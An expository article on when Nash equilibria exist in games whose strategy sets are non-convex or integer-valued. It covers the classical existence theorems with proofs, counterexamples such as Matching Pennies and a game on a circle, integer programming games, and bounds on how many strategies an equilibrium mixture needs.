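# When Nash equilibria exist in games with non-convex or integer strategy sets

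## Games, equilibria and the classical existence theorems

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Not every game has one. The best-known theorems that guarantee an equilibrium date from the early 1950s. Those that guarantee one without randomising require each player's set of options to be convex, meaning that it has no gaps, holes or dents, so a player who can choose 2 or 3 can also choose 2.4. Many real decisions don't meet this condition. An airline buys whole aircraft, a firm enters a market or stays out, and a power station runs above some minimum output or not at all. Such games may still have an equilibrium, but its existence has to be proved another way, and it helps to know first how the classical proof uses convexity.

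### Games and equilibria

A game here has finitely many players. Each player $i$ has a strategy set $S_i$, which contains all the pure strategies open to that player, and a payoff function $u_i$. A strategy profile $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ lists one strategy for every player, and $u_i(s)$ is what player $i$ receives under that profile. Players choose independently, and each wants the largest payoff available. Write $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except $i$. A best response to $s_{-i}$ is a strategy $s_i$ in $S_i$ with

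$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(t, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } t \in S_i.$$

A pure equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. Cournot formulated the idea before Nash, for competition among a few firms, as Arrow and Debreu (1954) note in a footnote to *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*.

Take one of the small examples in Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). The first player picks a row, the second picks a column, and each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

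| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| b | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

The first player's best response to α is a, which gives a payoff of 1 instead of −4. The second player's best response to a is α, which gives 2 instead of −4. So (a, α) is a pure equilibrium, and the same check shows that (b, β) is too. At each of the other two strategy pairs, either player would gain by switching alone.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategy set, and its support, if the mixture is finite, is the set of pure strategies that have positive probability. Players mix independently and care about expected payoff. A mixed equilibrium is a profile of mixed strategies in which each is a best response to the others; a pure equilibrium is the special case where every player puts probability 1 on a single strategy. The game in the table above also has a mixed equilibrium in which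 the first player chooses a with probability 1/4 and the second chooses α with probability 3/8. The first player's expected payoff is $3/8 - 5/8 = -1/4$ from a and $-12/8 + 10/8 = -1/4$ from b. The second player also gets −1/4 from either column. Neither can gain by changing strategy, though both would be better off at either pure equilibrium.

That calculation applies a general test from Nash's paper. Because expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, a profile of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability is a best response. Checking pure deviations is enough, because for any mixed deviation some pure deviation does at least as well.

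### Four properties

The existence theorems use four terms, two about strategy sets and two about payoffs.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Non-example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex set | contains the whole segment between any two of its points | all numbers from 0 to 5 | the whole numbers from 0 to 5 |
| Compact set (in Euclidean space) | bounded, and contains every point that a sequence in it approaches | the interval from 0 to 1, with both ends | the same interval without the 1 |
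| Continuous payoff | a small enough change in the profile changes the payoff as little as one likes | $-(x-y)^2$ | 1 if $x > y$, and 0 otherwise |
| Quasi-concave payoff (on a convex set) | for every level $c$, the player's own strategies that pay at least $c$ form a convex set | $-(x - 1/3)^2$ on $[0,1]$ | $(x - 1/2)^2$ on $[0,1]$: only the two ends pay 1/4 or more |

Etessami (2026), in *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications*, describes a continuous function as one whose graph has no "jumps", which is accurate enough for most purposes here. Quasi-concavity is weaker than concavity. For example, $x^3$ on $[0,1]$ bends upwards, so it is not concave, but it is quasi-concave because it is always increasing, and so the strategies paying at least $c$ always form an interval or the empty set. On an interval, a payoff is quasi-concave if it never falls and then rises again as the player's own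 strategy increases. The existence theorems require quasi-concavity only in the player's own strategy, with the others' strategies fixed.

A finite set is compact, and any payoff function on finite strategy sets is continuous because every point is isolated. A game with finitely many strategies therefore always meets two of the four conditions. The convexity condition fails if any player has more than one strategy, and the definition of quasi-concavity does not apply on that player's strategy set.

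### Three theorems

The following three theorems all assume finitely many players with non-empty strategy sets. They are easy to confuse, partly because the same names recur.

> *Nash's theorem (1950, 1951).* If every strategy set is finite, the game has a mixed equilibrium.

By the Debreu–Glicksberg–Fan theorem (1952), a game has a pure equilibrium if every strategy set is a convex, compact subset of a Euclidean space, and every player's payoff is continuous in the whole profile and quasi-concave in that player's own strategy.

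> *Glicksberg's theorem (1952).* If every strategy set is compact and every payoff is continuous in the whole profile, the game has a mixed equilibrium.

Attributions for the Debreu–Glicksberg–Fan theorem vary. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3* credits all three, lecture notes from KTH (2015) credit only Glicksberg, and the notes of Narahari (2012), *Existence of Nash Equilibrium*, credit only Debreu. Debreu has the best claim to the statement. *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (Debreu 2013, the online reissue of a 1952 paper) covers a more general setting, in which the other agents' actions determine which actions an agent may choose. Arrow and Debreu needed that generality because what a consumer can afford depends on prices, which depend on other people's choices. Their version of the theorem, a lemma on what they called abstract economies, reduces to the statement above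 when each player's options are fixed.

In 1952, Glicksberg and Ky Fan independently extended Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, which extends the pure-equilibrium result to strategy sets in those spaces. In *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, Glicksberg (1952) also applied the extension to mixed strategies and obtained the mixed-equilibrium theorem, which allows the strategy sets to be any compact Hausdorff spaces (a class that includes every closed and bounded set in Euclidean space). That paper does not contain the quasi-concave theorem often named after Glicksberg.

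A strategy set can be convex without consisting of lotteries over pure strategies. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (Becker, Fries and colleagues, 2025) studies citizens who each control an equal share of a public budget and divide it among projects. The possible divisions have the same shape as the mixtures over a finite list of strategies, but each division is a pure strategy, and a citizen's utility from the resulting overall budget need not be linear in it. Nash's theorem therefore does not cover this game, but the Debreu–Glicksberg–Fan theorem does if the utilities are continuous and quasi-concave.

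### Kakutani's theorem

The proofs turn on fixed points. Brouwer's theorem, in Etessami's statement, is that every continuous function $f$ from a non-empty, compact, convex set in Euclidean space to itself has a point with $f(x^*) = x^*$. If every player always had exactly one best response, Brouwer would be enough. But players are often indifferent between several best responses, so the map from a profile to the best responses against it has to be set-valued. Shizuo Kakutani proved the version for set-valued maps in 1941:

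> *Kakutani's theorem.* Let $S$ be a non-empty, compact, convex subset of a Euclidean space. Let $\varphi$ assign to each point $x$ of $S$ a non-empty, convex subset $\varphi(x)$ of $S$. Suppose $\varphi$ has a closed graph, meaning that if $x^k \to x$, $y^k \to y$ and $y^k \in \varphi(x^k)$ for every $k$, then $y \in \varphi(x)$. Then some $x^*$ in $S$ satisfies $x^* \in \varphi(x^*)$.

In a survey lecture, Debreu (1975) traced the theorem to a lemma that John von Neumann proved in 1937 for a model of economic growth, and described Nash's 1950 paper as the first to apply the theorem to a problem of social equilibrium. Nash credited David Gale with suggesting its use.

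### The proof for convex strategy sets

The proof of the Debreu–Glicksberg–Fan theorem, which Narahari sets out in full, consists of checking Kakutani's conditions one at a time. Let $S = S_1 \times \dots \times S_n$ be the set of all profiles. Let $B_i(s_{-i})$ be player $i$'s set of best responses to $s_{-i}$, and combine these into one map on profiles:

$$B(s) = B_1(s_{-1}) \times \dots \times B_n(s_{-n}).$$

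A profile $s^*$ lies in $B(s^*)$ exactly when each $s_i^*$ is a best response to $s_{-i}^*$, so in any game the fixed points of $B$ are the pure equilibria.

1. *Best responses exist.* Fix $s_{-i}$. The payoff $u_i(\cdot, s_{-i})$ is a continuous function on the compact set $S_i$, and by Weierstrass's theorem a continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum. Hence $B_i(s_{-i})$ is non-empty. This step uses compactness and continuity. Without compactness, a player who wants the largest number below 1 has no best response.

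2. *The graph is closed.* Suppose profiles $x^k$ converge to $x$, profiles $y^k$ converge to $y$, and each $y_i^k$ is a best response to $x_{-i}^k$. Then for every alternative $t$ in $S_i$,
$$u_i(y_i^k, x_{-i}^k) \ge u_i(t, x_{-i}^k).$$
Let $k$ grow. Both sides converge, because $u_i$ is continuous, and a weak inequality survives in the limit, so $u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) \ge u_i(t, x_{-i})$. The limit $y_i$ is still in $S_i$ because $S_i$ is closed. So $y_i$ is a best response to $x_{-i}$. Here continuity in the player's own strategy alone would not be enough: the payoff has to be continuous in the whole profile, since the rivals' strategies are moving too.

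3. *Best-response sets are convex.* Let $M$ be the highest payoff that player $i$ can get against $s_{-i}$. Then
$$B_i(s_{-i}) = \{t \in S_i : u_i(t, s_{-i}) \ge M\},$$
which is one of the "at least this good" sets in the definition of quasi-concavity, and therefore convex. A product of convex sets is convex, so $B(s)$ is convex. Quasi-concavity enters the proof here and nowhere else.

4. *The space has the right shape.* Each $S_i$ is non-empty, compact and convex, so the product $S$ is too. This is where the proof needs convexity of the strategy sets themselves, as opposed to convexity of the best-response sets inside them.

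Kakutani's theorem now applies to $B$ on $S$ and gives a fixed point, which is a pure equilibrium.

Suppose two players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, with payoffs $-(x-y)^2$ and $-(x+y-1)^2$. The first player wants to match $y$, and the second wants to choose $1 - x$. Best responses are unique, and the best-response map $B$ sends $(x, y)$ to $(y, 1-x)$. This rotates the unit square a quarter turn about its centre. Only the centre stays fixed, so $(1/2, 1/2)$ is the only pure equilibrium. If each player could choose only 0 or 1, the possible strategy pairs would be the four corners of the square. The rotation moves every corner, so there would be no pure equilibrium.

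The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The game in Nash's table above has two pure equilibria even though its strategy sets are not convex. The conditions also do not guarantee a unique equilibrium, and the proof gives no practical way to find one.

### Back to finite games

Nash's theorem follows from the same argument once mixtures take the place of strategies. The mixtures over $m$ pure strategies are the lists of $m$ non-negative numbers that sum to 1. They form a segment when $m = 2$, a triangle when $m = 3$, and in general a compact, convex set called a simplex. Player $i$'s expected payoff from a profile $\sigma$ of mixtures is

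$$u_i(\sigma) = \sum_{s \in S} \Big( \prod_{j=1}^{n} \sigma_j(s_j) \Big) u_i(s).$$

Player $i$'s expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities, so it is continuous, and it is linear in player $i$'s own mixture, so it is quasi-concave in that mixture. The game in which mixtures are the strategies therefore has a pure equilibrium, which is a mixed equilibrium of the original game. Narahari's notes mistakenly appeal to quasi-concavity of the original payoffs, a property that is not defined on a finite strategy set. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, argued in this way directly from Kakutani's theorem, in barely a page.

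The 1951 paper replaced this with a proof from Brouwer's theorem, which Nash considered a big improvement. At a given profile of mixtures, let $g_{i\alpha}$ be the amount player $i$ would gain by switching to pure strategy $\alpha$, or zero if the switch would not help. Now shift each player's probabilities towards the strategies that would help, replacing the probability $p_{i\alpha}$ with

$$\frac{p_{i\alpha} + g_{i\alpha}}{1 + \sum_{\beta} g_{i\beta}}.$$

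This is a continuous map from the set of mixed profiles to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. At any profile, some strategy in player $i$'s support gives a payoff no higher than the player's current average, so $g_{i\alpha} = 0$ for that strategy. The map divides its probability by $1 + \sum_\beta g_{i\beta}$. At a fixed point this probability cannot change, so the sum must be zero and no switch helps player $i$. This holds for every player, so the fixed point is an equilibrium.

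Nash's argument relies on convexity, which comes from letting players choose lotteries over their strategies. Without lotteries, as Becker and colleagues note, the argument is not valid in general for discrete strategy sets. An integer game can still have a pure equilibrium, but neither Nash's theorem nor the Debreu–Glicksberg–Fan theorem establishes that it does.

Of the classical existence theorems, Glicksberg's applies most widely beyond convex strategy sets. It guarantees an equilibrium when the strategy sets are compact, the payoffs are continuous, and the players can randomise. The strategy sets can have any shape because the mixtures over any compact set form a convex set. The theorem therefore covers a finite list of integers, a circle, a pair of separate closed intervals, or a closed and bounded region in which some coordinates must be whole numbers and others can vary freely.

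## What convexity of the strategy set contributes

The three examples below show how much the Debreu–Glicksberg–Fan theorem depends on convex strategy sets. Each starts with a game that meets all the theorem's conditions and removes strategies until the sets are no longer convex, leaving the payoff formulas unchanged. Each player still has exactly one best response to any strategy the rival chooses, and the best-response map still has a closed graph, but the game no longer has a pure equilibrium.

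### Example A: an interval reduced to its endpoints

Iimura and Watanabe (2012), in *Existence of a pure strategy equilibrium in finite symmetric games*, give two players the strategy set $[0,1]$ and the payoffs

$$u_1 = 1 - 2|s_1 + s_2 - 1|, \qquad u_2 = 1 - 2|s_2 - s_1|.$$

Neither payoff can exceed 1. Player 1 reaches 1 only by choosing $s_1 = 1 - s_2$, and player 2 only by choosing $s_2 = s_1$. Both conditions hold only at $(1/2, 1/2)$, so that is the only pure equilibrium. The theorem applies because each payoff is continuous and, as a function of the player's own strategy, tent-shaped and therefore concave.

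Now let the players choose only 0 or 1. The same formulas give this table:

| | $s_2 = 0$ | $s_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1 = 0$ | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| $s_1 = 1$ | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

This is Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. In every cell of the payoff table the loser gains 2 by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium. As in the example after the classical proof, the best-response map is a quarter turn of the unit square, and its only fixed point, the centre, is missing from the restricted game.

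In this game, the missing strategy 1/2 differs from a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. If both players of Matching Pennies toss fair coins, each has an expected payoff of 0, whereas each gets 1 at $(1/2, 1/2)$ in the interval game.

### Example B: two yes-or-no decisions

Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso (2017), in *Existence of Nash equilibria on integer programming games*, study games in which linear constraints define each player's strategy set and some or all of the variables must be integers. Their smallest example has two firms, A and B, which choose $a$ and $b$ from $\{0,1\}$. Firm A maximises $18ab - 9a$ and firm B maximises $9b - 18ab$. There are only four profiles to check:

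| $(a, b)$ | A's payoff | B's payoff | Profitable deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | B switches to 1 and gets 9 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 9 | A switches to 1 and gets 9 |
| (1, 1) | 9 | −9 | B switches to 0 and gets 0 |
| (1, 0) | −9 | 0 | A switches to 0 and gets 0 |

Each deviation leads to the profile in the next row, and the last one leads back to the profile in the first row.

We can write the payoffs as $9a(2b-1)$ and $9b(1-2a)$. If the firms can choose any number in $[0,1]$, firm A wants $a = 1$ when $b$ is above 1/2, wants $a = 0$ when $b$ is below 1/2, and is indifferent between all its strategies when $b = 1/2$. Firm B is indifferent when $a = 1/2$, so $(1/2, 1/2)$ is a pure equilibrium.

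In this game, unlike Example A, the fractional strategy behaves like a lottery. Both payoffs are linear in $a$ and in $b$ separately, so choosing $a = 1/2$ gives the same expected payoff as a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. The pure equilibrium of the interval game is the mixed equilibrium of the yes-or-no game, with each fraction read as the probability of choosing 1. Whether filling in the gaps is equivalent to allowing lotteries therefore depends on the payoffs assigned to the new points, which is the main choice in constructing a convexified game.

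### Example C: a disc reduced to its edge

Examples A and B might suggest that the trouble comes from isolated points, and that a player who could move smoothly from one strategy to another would be safe. A circle shows otherwise. Let player 1 choose a point $p$ and player 2 a point $q$, and let $R$ be the anticlockwise quarter turn about the centre. Player 1 wants to match player 2, and player 2 wants to be a quarter turn ahead of player 1:

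$$u_1 = -\|p - q\|^2, \qquad u_2 = -\|q - Rp\|^2.$$

Suppose first that both players choose from the full unit disc. The best responses are $p = q$ and $q = Rp$, so an equilibrium requires $p = Rp$, which only the centre satisfies. There, each player gets 0, the highest possible payoff.

On the circle that bounds the disc, the payoffs are $2\cos\delta - 2$ for player 1 and $2\sin\delta - 2$ for player 2, where $\delta$ is the angle by which $q$ is ahead of $p$. The first is at its maximum only when $\delta = 0$ and the second only when $\delta = 90°$, so at every profile at least one player can gain by moving. If the players take turns to respond, they keep moving round the circle and never settle.

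The circle is compact and connected, and each player's best response varies continuously with the other's choice. The problem is the hole in the middle. Not every non-convex set has a hole; a disc with a dent in its edge, unlike the circle, is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself.

### More integers

Giving the players a longer list of integers does not by itself restore an equilibrium. Sagratella (2015), in *Computing all solutions of Nash equilibrium problems with discrete strategy sets*, has two players choose integers $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 9. Stated as payoffs instead of costs, they maximise

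$$9x - xy - \tfrac12 x^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad xy - \tfrac12 y^2.$$

Two players choose integers $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 9, and their best responses are $x = 9 - y$ and $y = x$. Each best response is always an integer the player can choose, but an equilibrium would need $2x = 9$, so there is none. If the players can choose any real number from 0 to 9, the same payoffs give exactly one equilibrium, at $(4.5, 4.5)$. This continuous game satisfies strong monotonicity, a condition on the slopes of the payoffs that rules out a second equilibrium. Sagratella points out that even strong monotonicity and compactness together do not guarantee an equilibrium in integers.

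If $[0,1]$ in Example A is divided into $m$ equal steps, so that the players choose from $0, 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$, an equilibrium exists only when $m$ is even, because 1/2 is then one of the choices. Going from 1,000 steps to 1,001 therefore removes the equilibrium. A finer grid does reduce what a player can gain by deviating, however. When $m$ is odd, both players can choose the grid point just below 1/2. Player 2 then has no reason to move, and player 1 can gain only $2/m$, which is about 0.002 for 1,001 steps. This is an epsilon-equilibrium, a profile from which no player can gain more than a small amount epsilon by deviating alone.

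### Continuity on a finite set

*Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2007) defines continuous games as games with compact strategy sets (in any space with a notion of distance) and continuous payoffs. The paper lists finite games with arbitrary payoffs as a special case, because every payoff on finite strategy sets is continuous.

In the interval version of Example B, A's best response goes from 0 to 1 as $b$ rises past 1/2. At $b = 1/2$, continuity makes both 0 and 1 best responses, and concavity adds everything between them, so the graph of best responses has no break. When $b$ can be only 0 or 1, A's best response jumps. A theorem that guarantees pure equilibria in finite games needs some other assumption that limits such jumps or keeps them from ruling out an equilibrium.

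### Quasi-concavity on a set with gaps

The usual definition of quasi-concavity also stops working, because it requires the strategies that yield at least a given payoff to form a convex set. Suppose a player chooses an integer from 0 to 9, and the payoff rises to a maximum at 4 and 5 and then falls. The set of best choices, $\{4, 5\}$, is not convex because it lacks 4.5, even though the payoff has the single hump that quasi-concavity is meant to capture. The same problem arises on a circle, where the segment between any two distinct points leaves the set.

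An obvious repair is to require only that, for every level $c$, the set of strategies with payoff at least $c$ contain every *allowed* strategy in its convex hull. For a list of integers, this means that the payoff never falls and then rises again, which is the single-peaked condition. This restricts the payoffs once there are three or more strategies. Iimura and Watanabe illustrate this with Rock-Paper-Scissors. Number Rock, Paper and Scissors 0, 1 and 2. Against Scissors, their payoffs are 1, −1 and 0, so the payoff falls and then rises. Renumbering doesn't help, because the middle strategy always loses to some strategy against which both of the others do better.

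But on some strategy sets, every payoff function satisfies the repaired condition. This happens whenever no strategy lies in the convex hull of the others, as with the set {0, 1}, any list of yes-or-no decisions (the corners of a cube), and the circle. Examples A, B and C therefore satisfy the condition but still have no pure equilibrium. Stronger discrete notions of concavity can have the same problem. Iimura and Watanabe note that every function on the corners of a unit cube is integrally concave, and they also assume that the game is symmetric to prove that a pure equilibrium exists.

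### Integer games that have a pure equilibrium

As Nash's table showed, convexity is not necessary either. Here is a small integer game from Dragotto and Scatamacchia (2021), in *The ZERO Regrets Algorithm*. Each of two players can pack one of two items, or neither; a weight limit rules out packing both. The payoffs depend on whether the players choose the same item:

| | Neither | First item | Second item |
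|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| First item | 6, 0 | 2, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Second item | 1, 0 | 1, 4 | 7, 1 |

The column player does best with the first item in every row. Against that choice, the row player gets 0, 2 or 1, so also takes the first item. The pair (first item, first item) is the only pure equilibrium, and we can find it without assuming anything about the shape of the strategy sets.

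Removing strategies from a game can remove the equilibrium, as in Examples A to C, but it also removes deviations, which can only make the remaining profiles more stable. It follows, as Sagratella notes, that if an equilibrium of the convex game consists of integers, it is still an equilibrium when the players may choose only integers.

Removing deviations can also create equilibria that the convex game doesn't have. In another of Sagratella's examples, two players again choose integers from 0 to 9. The first maximises $72x - 7xy - \tfrac92 x^2$, and the second has the same payoff with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. If the players could choose any real number from 0 to 9, the only equilibrium would be $(4.5, 4.5)$. With integers there are four equilibria, $(3,6)$, $(4,5)$, $(5,4)$ and $(6,3)$. At $(4,5)$, the first player's payoff would peak at $37/9$, or about 4.11, and the second's at $44/9$, or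 about 4.89. Each payoff is symmetric about its peak, so each player's best integer is the one nearest the peak, which is 4 for the first player and 5 for the second.

Such equilibria need not lie close to the one in the convex game. Todd (2013), in *Computation, Multiplicity, and Comparative Statics of Cournot Equilibria in Integers*, considers firms that choose how many units to produce when the market price falls linearly with total output. With convex quadratic costs, this game always has a pure equilibrium in whole units. In one of Todd's examples, 100 identical firms face a price of 1,101 minus total output, and producing $q$ units costs a firm $q + 999.5q^2$. If the firms can produce fractions of a unit, each makes about 0.52 units in equilibrium, for a total of just over 52. If they must produce whole units, the only equilibrium has every firm producing one, for a total of 100. The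 price is then 1,001 and one unit costs 1,000.5 to produce, so each firm earns 0.5. A firm would earn 0 by producing nothing and would lose money by producing two units.

Sometimes the integer game has a pure equilibrium and the convex game does not. Dixon (1993), in *Integer Pricing and Bertrand-Edgeworth Oligopoly with Strictly Convex Costs*, analyses firms that compete by setting prices. A pure equilibrium generically fails to exist when prices can be any number, but one can exist near the competitive price when prices must be whole numbers of pennies. This is because a firm that would gain from a very small price change may lose from a change of a whole penny.

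### Convex sets with the wrong payoffs

Games like Dixon's continuous one show that a convex strategy set does not guarantee a pure equilibrium without suitable payoffs. Payoffs in that game can jump when one firm undercuts another, but a pure equilibrium can also fail to exist with continuous payoffs. Li and Zheng (2024) study a seeker and a hider who each choose a point in a compact, convex territory. The hider's payoff is the distance between the two points, and the seeker's is minus that distance. If the territory has more than one point, no pure equilibrium exists, because the seeker's only best response is to choose the hider's point, and the hider would then do better at any other point.

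On the interval $[0,1]$, a hider facing a seeker at 1/2 has exactly two best responses, 0 and 1. This best-response set is not convex, so the classical proof fails at the step that uses quasi-concavity, one step earlier than in Examples A to C. Adding strategies cannot help, since the interval has no gaps.

A payoff table alone does not always show which of the two failures is responsible. If the seeker and the hider can choose only 0 or 1, their game is also Matching Pennies with rescaled payoffs. The same four cells can therefore come from Example A, where restoring the missing strategies brings back a pure equilibrium, or from the seeker and hider, where it does not. The two games differ only in their payoffs at fractional strategies, which nobody can choose when the decision is whether to enter a market.

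## Mixed equilibria on bounded strategy sets of any shape

A firm that must either enter a market or stay out can still randomize, for example by entering with probability 1/2. Glicksberg's theorem shows that when players can randomize, an equilibrium exists for any compact strategy sets, provided the payoffs are continuous. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, trace the result to Ville, who proved it in 1938 for two-player zero-sum games on unit intervals.

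### Why lotteries restore convexity

Let $S$ be a compact set and $\Delta(S)$ the set of all probability distributions on it. $\Delta(S)$ is convex whatever the shape of $S$, because if $\mu$ and $\nu$ are distributions on $S$, so is $t\mu + (1-t)\nu$, which means drawing from $\mu$ with probability $t$ and from $\nu$ otherwise. For example, if $S$ is a circle, the segment between two opposite points lies outside $S$ except at its ends, but choosing randomly between the two points always gives a point in $S$.

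Whether $\Delta(S)$ is compact depends on the definition of convergence for distributions. In the weak topology, distributions $\mu^k$ converge to $\mu$ if the average of every continuous function under $\mu^k$ converges to its average under $\mu$. For example, choosing $1/k$ with certainty converges to choosing 0 with certainty, and an even lottery over $1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$ converges to the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$. A stricter notion that compared the probabilities of individual points would rule out the first example, because the probability of choosing exactly 0 is zero for every $k$ but 1 in the limit. In the weak topology, $\Delta(S)$ is compact whenever $S$ is.

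As in finite games, expected payoff is linear in a player's own distribution, and so quasi-concave. It is also jointly continuous in all the players' distributions, because a finite sum of products, with each factor depending on one player's strategy, can approximate the payoff as closely as desired. Since players randomise independently, the expectation of each product is the product of its factors' expectations, and each of these changes continuously with that player's distribution.

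### Glicksberg's proof

The classical proof now carries over with $\Delta(S_i)$ in place of $S_i$, and only the fixed-point theorem needs replacing. Kakutani's theorem applies in Euclidean space, but the distributions on an interval form an infinite-dimensional set. Glicksberg solved this by approximation. Since the set of mixed profiles is compact, for any small tolerance it contains finitely many points such that every profile is within the tolerance of at least one. The convex hull of those points is finite-dimensional, so Kakutani's theorem applies there to a loosened best-response map, which includes any profile within the tolerance of a true best response. This gives a profile that is within the tolerance of one of its own best responses. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, these profiles have an accumulation point by compactness, and that point is a best response to itself because the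 best-response map has a closed graph.

*Characterization and Computation of Equilibria in Infinite Games* (Stein, 2007) gives a second proof, which needs only Nash's theorem for finite games. The proof covers compact strategy sets with a notion of distance, which include every compact set in Euclidean space.

1. Choose $\varepsilon > 0$. Continuity on a compact set gives a distance $\delta$ such that a player who moves by less than $\delta$ changes their own payoff by less than $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. The same holds against mixtures, since an average of small changes is small.
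2. From each strategy set, pick a finite grid that comes within $\delta$ of every strategy. By Nash's theorem, the game on the grids has a mixed equilibrium $\sigma$.
3. Any strategy off the grid pays at most $\varepsilon$ more than a nearby grid strategy, which in turn pays no more than $\sigma$ does. So $\sigma$ is an epsilon-equilibrium of the original game.
4. Let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. Some subsequence of these profiles converges, and by continuity no player can gain anything by deviating from the limit.

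The proof also gives a sufficient grid size. For example, if a player's payoff changes by at most 10 per unit of their own strategy on $[0,1]$, 500 evenly spaced points are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In Example A, whether a pure equilibrium exists depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd, but a mixed equilibrium exists on every grid.

### Integer programming games

In an integer programming game, player $p$'s strategy set has the form

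$$X^p = \{x \ge 0 : A^p x \le b^p,\ x_1, \dots, x_B \text{ whole numbers}\}.$$

Any variables after the first $B$ can take fractional values. Carvalho and colleagues apply Glicksberg's theorem to these games:

> If every strategy set in an integer programming game is non-empty and bounded, and every payoff function is continuous in the whole strategy profile, the game has a mixed equilibrium.

The only thing left to check is that $X^p$ is closed. Suppose a sequence of feasible plans converges. Weak inequalities still hold in the limit, and a whole-number coordinate that converges must eventually stop changing, so the limit is feasible too. Since $X^p$ is closed and bounded, it is compact, and Glicksberg's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium. *Integer Programming Games* (Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues, 2023) defines a broader class by constraints $g(x) \ge 0$, which can be curved as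 well as linear. The same argument works for this class as long as $g$ is continuous.

If all the variables are integers, a bounded strategy set is finite and Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium. Glicksberg's theorem is needed when some variables are continuous, as in the competitive lot-sizing game. In each period, a firm either pays a setup cost and produces any amount up to its capacity $M$, or produces nothing. With $y = 1$ for a setup and $x$ for the amount produced, the constraints are $y \in \{0,1\}$ and $0 \le x \le My$. The feasible pairs $(y,x)$ are the point $(0,0)$ and a separate segment from $(1,0)$ to $(1,M)$. Over $T$ periods there can be $2^T$ pieces, one for each choice of setup periods. Firms can also store what they make, and the price in each period falls linearly with the total amount sold. Limits on production also limit sales and stocks, and profit is a polynomial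 in the firms' decisions and therefore continuous, so a mixed equilibrium exists.

### How many strategies a player needs to mix

Glicksberg's theorem puts no limit on how complicated the equilibrium mixtures are. Some continuous games have no equilibrium in which the players mix finitely many strategies. One case of a construction in Stein's thesis has two players choose $x$ and $y$ from $[0,1]$, with payoffs

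$$u_1 = -u_2 = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^k}\Big(x^k - \frac{1}{k+1}\Big)\Big(y^k - \frac{1}{k+1}\Big).$$

The average of $x^k$ under the uniform distribution is $1/(k+1)$. If one player chooses uniformly, every term averages to zero and the other player gets 0 from any strategy, so both choosing uniformly is an equilibrium.

The equilibrium in which both players choose uniformly is the only one. Either player can secure 0 by choosing uniformly, so both get exactly 0 in any equilibrium. Against player 2's equilibrium mixture, player 1's payoff as a function of $x$ is then a power series that is never positive and whose average over $[0,1]$ is 0. The series converges beyond the interval, so it has only finitely many zeros in $[0,1]$ unless it is zero everywhere. If it had only finitely many zeros, its average would be negative, so it must be zero everywhere. All the averages of $y^k$ under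 player 2's mixture therefore match those of the uniform distribution, and on $[0,1]$ these averages determine the distribution. The same argument applies to player 1's mixture.

Stein and colleagues show that finite mixtures are enough when payoffs are separable, meaning that every player's payoff is a finite sum of products of continuous functions of one player's strategy each:

$$u_i(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{ik} \prod_{j=1}^{n} g_{jk}(s_j).$$

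The functions $g_{jk}$ are the same in every player's payoff, and only the coefficients $c_{ik}$ differ. We write $m_i$ for the number of different functions among $g_{i1}, \dots, g_{iK}$, the functions of player $i$'s strategy. Every polynomial is separable; for example, $-(x-y)^2 = -x^2 + 2xy - y^2$. Every payoff on finite strategy sets is also separable, but the payoff $-|x-y|$ on an interval is not.

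> *Support bound.* Every separable game has a mixed equilibrium in which each player $i$ mixes at most $m_i + 1$ pure strategies.

The bound follows from Carathéodory's theorem that any point in the convex hull of a set in $\mathbb{R}^m$ is a weighted average of at most $m+1$ points of the set. Let $f_i(s_i)$ be the vector of player $i$'s $m_i$ functions. When player $i$ randomises, expected payoffs depend on the mixture only through the average of this vector. The average lies in the convex hull of the vectors that pure strategies produce, because those vectors form a compact set and the hull of a compact set in $\mathbb{R}^{m_i}$ is closed. By the theorem, some mixture of at most $m_i + 1$ pure strategies has the same average. An equilibrium exists by Glicksberg's theorem. If player $i$ switches from their equilibrium mixture to the simpler one with the same average, nobody's payoff from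 any strategy changes, so the profile is still an equilibrium. The other players' mixtures can then be simplified in turn. A constant function does not count towards $m_i$, since its average is always the same.

Counting only the functions of $s_i$ that appear in the rivals' payoffs gives a sharper bound. All the strategies that player $i$ mixes are best responses, so they give player $i$ the same payoff, and shifting probability among them does not change that payoff. The shift preserves the equilibrium if it also leaves the rivals' payoffs unchanged. If those payoffs involve $r_i$ non-constant functions of $s_i$, then player $i$ needs to mix at most $r_i + 1$ strategies.

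Stein and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game on $[-1,1]$:

$$u_1 = 2xy + 3y^3 - 2x^3 - x - 3x^2y^2, \qquad u_2 = 2x^2y^2 - 4y^3 - x^2 + 4y + x^2y.$$

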